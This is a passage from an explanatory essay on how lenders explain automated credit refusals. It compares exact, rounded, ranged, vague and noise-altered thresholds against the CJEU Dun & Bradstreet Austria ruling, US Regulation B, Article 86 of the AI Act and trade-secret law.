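Most statements of uncertainty come from someone who doesn't know the exact answer. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has no better information to share, but the bank knows that the threshold is £1,000 and has chosen not to say so. The notice misleads applicants who take "about £930" for an honest estimate. If the bank explains that it changed the figure to protect its model, applicants may respect its openness or resent the change, and results about honest uncertainty can't show which reaction to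 expect.

If the noise is drawn once per model, stating a probability would mislead customers even if the formula behind it were correct. Suppose the bank adds padding of £230, so that the stated figure is high enough in 95% of possible draws. The letter might then call the figure "95% certain to be enough". But the bank has already made its draw and gives everyone the same figure, so it is either enough for all of them or too low for all of them. The bank can find out which by comparing the figure with £1,000.

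## What people are entitled to know about a decision

Transparency is what a person can find out about a decision and check, whether or not they like the explanation.

Suppose the 40-year-old has now saved £1,250, but a processing error makes the bank refuse the loan again. Whether the applicant can tell that something is wrong depends on what the first letter gave as the threshold:

- With "above £1,000", the applicant can see that the second refusal is a mistake.
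- With a figure rounded up to £1,200, the applicant can see it too, though someone with £1,100 couldn't.
- With a range of £500 to £1,500, the applicant can't be sure, because the threshold might be £1,400.
- With "slightly more savings", no later refusal can contradict the letter, however much the applicant saves.
- With a noisy figure of £930, the applicant will complain, and rightly. But someone with £950 will complain too, although the model treated them correctly.

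Rounding a threshold or giving it as a range makes a decision less transparent, but people whose values fall outside the rounding error or the range can still check the decision. Describing the threshold in vague words leaves almost nothing to check, and adding noise to it without saying so makes the check unreliable.

### The phone contract in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this information must include.

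A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had acted on.

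The Vienna court that handled her case appointed an expert, who thought the agency should at least disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the "precise intervals" within which different data get the same value. The edges of those intervals are thresholds. If savings up to £1,000 earn no points and anything more earns ten, disclosing the intervals reveals the £1,000 threshold.

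The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The court did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation's main purpose is to let people contest the decision, and the agency must provide it even if the system is complex.

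The judgment also comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. The Vienna court could, but doesn't have to, find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". The judgment doesn't mention thresholds or how exact the answer has to be, so the following table is an inference from its wording.

| Reply to the 40-year-old with £400 | Does it fit the judgment? |
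|---|---|
| Savings above £1,000 would have been enough | Yes, this is the kind of statement the court describes |
| The threshold is between £800 and £1,200 | Probably, because it is true and limits the size of the change |
| You needed slightly more savings | Doubtful, because it gives the direction but hardly the extent |
| Savings above £930 would have been enough (noise) | No, because savings of £950 would not have changed the result |

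The words "actually applied" are the main obstacle to adding noise to the thresholds given in explanations. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result the operator used, including why that result differed from the score it gave CK. A bank that states a threshold of £930 but uses £1,000 to decide loans has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind.

Even an exact counterfactual may not show all the data the bank used. The letter to the 40-year-old mentions only savings, although the model also used the applicant's age. The bank could add a sentence saying that it considered both.

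The court dealt with mistakes in the data separately. People already have a right to see the personal data a company holds about them, so they can find a wrong entry without learning the threshold.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret freed it from telling CK any more. The Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets can limit the right to an explanation, but held that a company can't use them to refuse all information. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule.

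A bank therefore can't settle the conflict on its own by blurring a figure that the applicant is entitled to. It could argue that giving a true range satisfies its duty to explain. Undisclosed noise is harder to defend this way because it makes the explanation wrong.

The bank might also have trouble showing that its threshold is a trade secret. Under EU law, a trade secret must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A service that answers "What if?" questions for free reveals the savings threshold in about fourteen predictions, so a customer could argue that the threshold is readily accessible.

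*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right's effectiveness, partly because it excludes decisions in which a person plays a real part. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, explains that an earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA narrowed this gap. Under that ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it.

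### American refusal notices

American lenders don't have to disclose their thresholds when they refuse credit, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary from the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states in *Comment for 1002.9* that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". For the 40-year-old, "savings" would therefore be enough, and "slightly more savings" is more than the rule requires.

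The notice can still include a credit score, because a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any score they used, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (five in some cases). But the score isn't the threshold for any single factor, and lenders must still give their own reasons in addition to the factors behind the score.

The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must "accurately describe" factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. Adding true but irrelevant conditions to a rule would be risky, because readers would take those conditions for reasons. Adding noise changes the figure but leaves the factor correct, and the commentary doesn't address that case. A lender has little reason to take the risk, since it can lawfully hide the threshold by giving no figure.

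An accurate reason is also different from advice on how to get the loan. For the 22-year-old with £300, an accurate notice would give only age, because the two-split tree refuses the application at that split, before reaching savings. For scoring systems, one method in the commentary picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. That shows where the applicant was weak, but not which change would have reversed the decision.

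The CFPB withdrew its guidance on algorithms on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. That guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), had told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The bureau also withdrew a later circular on using its sample forms to give reasons, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025). The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the rule applies to algorithms, but the rule and its official commentary still require specific, accurate reasons.

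### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that this right covers credit scoring. They also think it goes further than the GDPR, because it can apply when a person makes the final decision, as long as the system could substantially influence the outcome. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

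The article doesn't define the "main elements" of a decision, so they could be the savings requirement or its exact value. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) suggests that the article may make explanations of individual decisions more important. The paper's example of a counterfactual includes an exact figure, since the lender would have granted the loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower.

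Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act that July and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date.

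A customer whom a bank refuses credit in December 2026 may still be unable to use the AI Act's right to an explanation, for two reasons. First, the provision that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, so a bank could argue that its model doesn't count as high-risk yet. Second, systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers every credit model now in use. A court might read these provisions differently, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a request. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were not yet law in August 2026.

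### Secrecy and its critics

Lenders defend secrecy first as a way to protect their investment. A bank builds its model from years of lending and learns where to set the thresholds by losing money on bad loans. A rival that reconstructs the model from explanations gets the benefit without the losses. Even *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), which warns that explanations can harm users, accepts that they may expose trade secrets and help someone reverse-engineer a model. American courts have sometimes protected such secrets when far more than a loan was at stake. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes how they accepted the lack of an explanation for COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending, because the decision had a separate rationale.

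The second defence is that hiding the threshold prevents gaming. If many applicants borrow money for a week to pass the savings threshold, savings no longer predict repayment. The bank then makes more bad loans, and honest borrowers pay for them through higher interest rates.

Critics answer that people can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The Court of Justice justified the right to an explanation in the same way. The Vienna court added that people must be able to verify what a company tells them. Otherwise the right would be "meaningless and useless", because any company could provide false information. CK's misleadingly good score shows that this concern is realistic. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a more deliberate case, in which a company blames a refusal on insufficient income although income had no effect on the output.

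Secrecy also makes discrimination harder to detect. Suppose the bank requires savings above £1,000 from one group and above £1,100 from another. If its letters state the exact thresholds, two applicants, one from each group, can discover this by comparing letters. If the bank adds fresh Laplace noise of scale £100 to each letter, they would need about 16 letters from each group before the gap was twice its standard error, a common standard of evidence. If the bank instead draws its noise once per model, there is about a 28% chance that the group with the higher requirement would appear to have the lower one, and collecting more letters wouldn't correct this. If the bank rounded thresholds up to the next multiple of £300, both groups would see £1,200.

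The conflict is hard to avoid here because the same collection of letters can reveal both the discrimination and the model. Someone contesting a single refusal needs much less information, usually one threshold and the data the bank used.

### Exact values for auditors and courts

One way to reduce this conflict is tiered access, in which auditors and courts see the exact thresholds and the public sees approximate ones. Auditors can then compare £1,000 with £1,100 directly, without collecting letters. They can also check public statements, such as the claim that savings above £1,500 are always enough for applicants over 25.

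European law already contains parts of such a system. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. Since the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, a company that considers an explanation a trade secret must give it to the authority or a court, which decides how much of it to pass on to the person concerned. In lawsuits over trade secrets, judges can limit who sees a document, but they must give access to at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation about AI systems through the authorities that supervise the market.

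Tiered access can be slow, however, and few people would fight as long as CK did over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

An auditor who checks the model may also miss an error in one person's application. The applicant with £1,250 has to suspect the mistake first, and the range of £500 to £1,500 gives them no reason to. The bank therefore has to make the public version true and fairly narrow, or offer a human review to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for a complaint. The GDPR already requires such a review for many automated decisions.

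Tiered access also does little to stop an attacker who can test invented applicants.

### Whether undisclosed noise is deception

A bank that tells an applicant "savings above £930 would have been enough", and doesn't mention the noise, could be accused of deception. The accusation depends on four premises:

1. The statement is false.
2. The bank knows that it is false.
3. The applicant can reasonably be expected to believe it.
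4. The bank intends the applicant to believe it.

The first premise is true because the bank would refuse the same person with £950. It would be false if the bank drew its noise only from the positive half of the distribution, since the stated figure would then always be high enough.

A program draws the noise, and no employee needs to know the result. The bank could cite this to dispute the second premise, but it can hardly plead ignorance when it knows its own threshold, chose to add the noise and could easily check the result.

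The third premise is also hard to dispute. The figure comes from the organisation that makes the decision, it looks exact, and the letter gives no reason to think it isn't.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the bank can say that it wants to mislead people who copy models and would prefer applicants not to be affected. But the noise doesn't need to be secret to work against copying, so the bank could disclose it and keep most of the small protection it has. If the bank stays silent because it wants applicants to keep trusting the figure, it intends them to believe something false. If it never considered them, "careless" may be a better word than "deceptive", at least for people who think that deception requires intent, though the applicant is refused at £950 either way.

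The first and third premises fail if the bank discloses the noise. A letter might read "about £930, but we alter this figure at random to protect our model, and you may need up to £300 more". The bank is then no longer presenting £930 as enough, and the applicant has no reason to believe that it is. The warning has to be next to the figure. Few participants in the worldwide climate-report study clicked a link to the definitions, so a warning on another page would probably leave most applicants believing that £930 is enough.

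The bank can avoid the problem more simply by rounding the threshold and saying that it has done so. If the threshold is £1,130, the bank can write that savings above £1,200 would have been enough and that it has rounded this figure up to the next £100. Both statements are true, and the applicant can act on them without risking another refusal.

Rounding to the nearest £100 without saying so is a borderline case. The bank would state £1,100, which is too low. But readers often treat a round number as approximate, so the third premise is weaker here than for £930.
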